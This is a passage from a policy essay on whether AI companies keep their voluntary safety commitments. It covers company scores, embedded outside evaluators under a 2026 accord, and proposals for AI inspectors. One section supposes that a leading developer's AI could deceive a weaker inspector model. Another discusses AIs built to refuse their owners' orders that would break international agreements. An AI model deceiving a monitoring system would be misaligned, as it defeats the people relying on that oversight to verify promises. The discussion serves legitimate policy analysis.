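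In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

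| Company | Share of the 30 items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Palantir | 47% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Scale AI | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the paper gives an average of 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets no points in the text and full marks in the detailed results. Companies averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 35 per cent on testing their models for dangers.

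The commitment closest to benefit sharing was to support work on society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change, help train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI. Companies scored 35 per cent on average, and none met the item on helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic, which ranked second overall, scored zero on this commitment. A company's safety record may therefore be a poor guide to its record on sharing.

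The study measures what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others and still score zero. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since they might have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report on each one, perhaps after six months.

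The scores stop at the end of 2024. Since then, companies have made a new set of promises, which include letting outsiders in.

### Outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page with four layers of safety checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and does not mention sharing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or standard way of testing.

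In October Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

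OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI says it meets the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible. At a meeting with the government on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

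METR's staff at Anthropic are probably better placed than any other outsiders to see what a developer keeps for itself. They could learn which models Anthropic uses internally, and for how long before release. But their task is to assess risk, and without customer data they would struggle to compare how Anthropic treats American and Kenyan applicants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so METR might not be able to publish the figures that matter most for checking a promise to share.

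Governments that buy from these companies could ask them to have their evaluators also check when internal use of each model began, what share of the chips it used, and how long applicants from each country waited. That would cost little, since the evaluators already work inside the companies. But the companies would still choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, which is also its business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

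### AI systems as inspectors and guarantors

An AI inspector could check a promise without exposing trade secrets. A developer might let it read every log and customer file, on condition that it reported only whether the developer had kept its promise. Scher and Thiergart think a system both sides trusted could check complicated claims without revealing the evidence, but that this depends on favourable progress in AI.

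Choosing who builds the AI inspector is difficult. If the leader supplied it, recipients would have to trust the leader. If the recipients supplied it, they might have only a weaker model, which the leader's best AI could perhaps deceive. The two sides could build one together from a model both had examined, but testing cannot yet prove that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot serve as a certificate.

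Scher and Thiergart also discuss building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. If it worked, a government that ordered its AI to stop paying Kenya would be refused. In the inequality, this would act like a high R that did not depend on who was in office, so it could in principle make even a dominant promiser keep its promise.

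However, whoever controls the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. The founders of a joint project could prevent that by splitting the key to the weights, but the leader could still train another model that doesn't refuse, or give the order to human officials. The AI would also need an interpretation of the agreement. Suppliers and recipients have disagreed for decades about what Article IV of the nuclear treaty means, and a machine that enforced one side's reading would give that side a great deal of power. Recipients might also hesitate to ask for powerful AI systems that their owners cannot overrule, even if the systems only refuse orders.

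### When everyone can see the breach

If inspectors in the example raise the chance of detection from 50 to 100 per cent, the expected cost of cheating rises from 3.6 to 7.2 for a promiser that still needs others. That is more than the 5 it would save by cheating, so it keeps its promise. For a dominant promiser, with V = 1 and L = 0, the expected cost rises only from 0.45 to 0.9, so it cheats either way.

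Inspectors could at least warn recipients that the leading developer was starting to keep its best models for itself, while recipients still had time to find another supplier or withhold something the developer needed. But a developer that no longer needed anyone could expel the inspectors or ignore their findings. The OECD publishes the gap between rich countries' aid and the 0.7 per cent target every year, and most donors still miss the target. When the US government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June, Britain knew at once but could do nothing about it.
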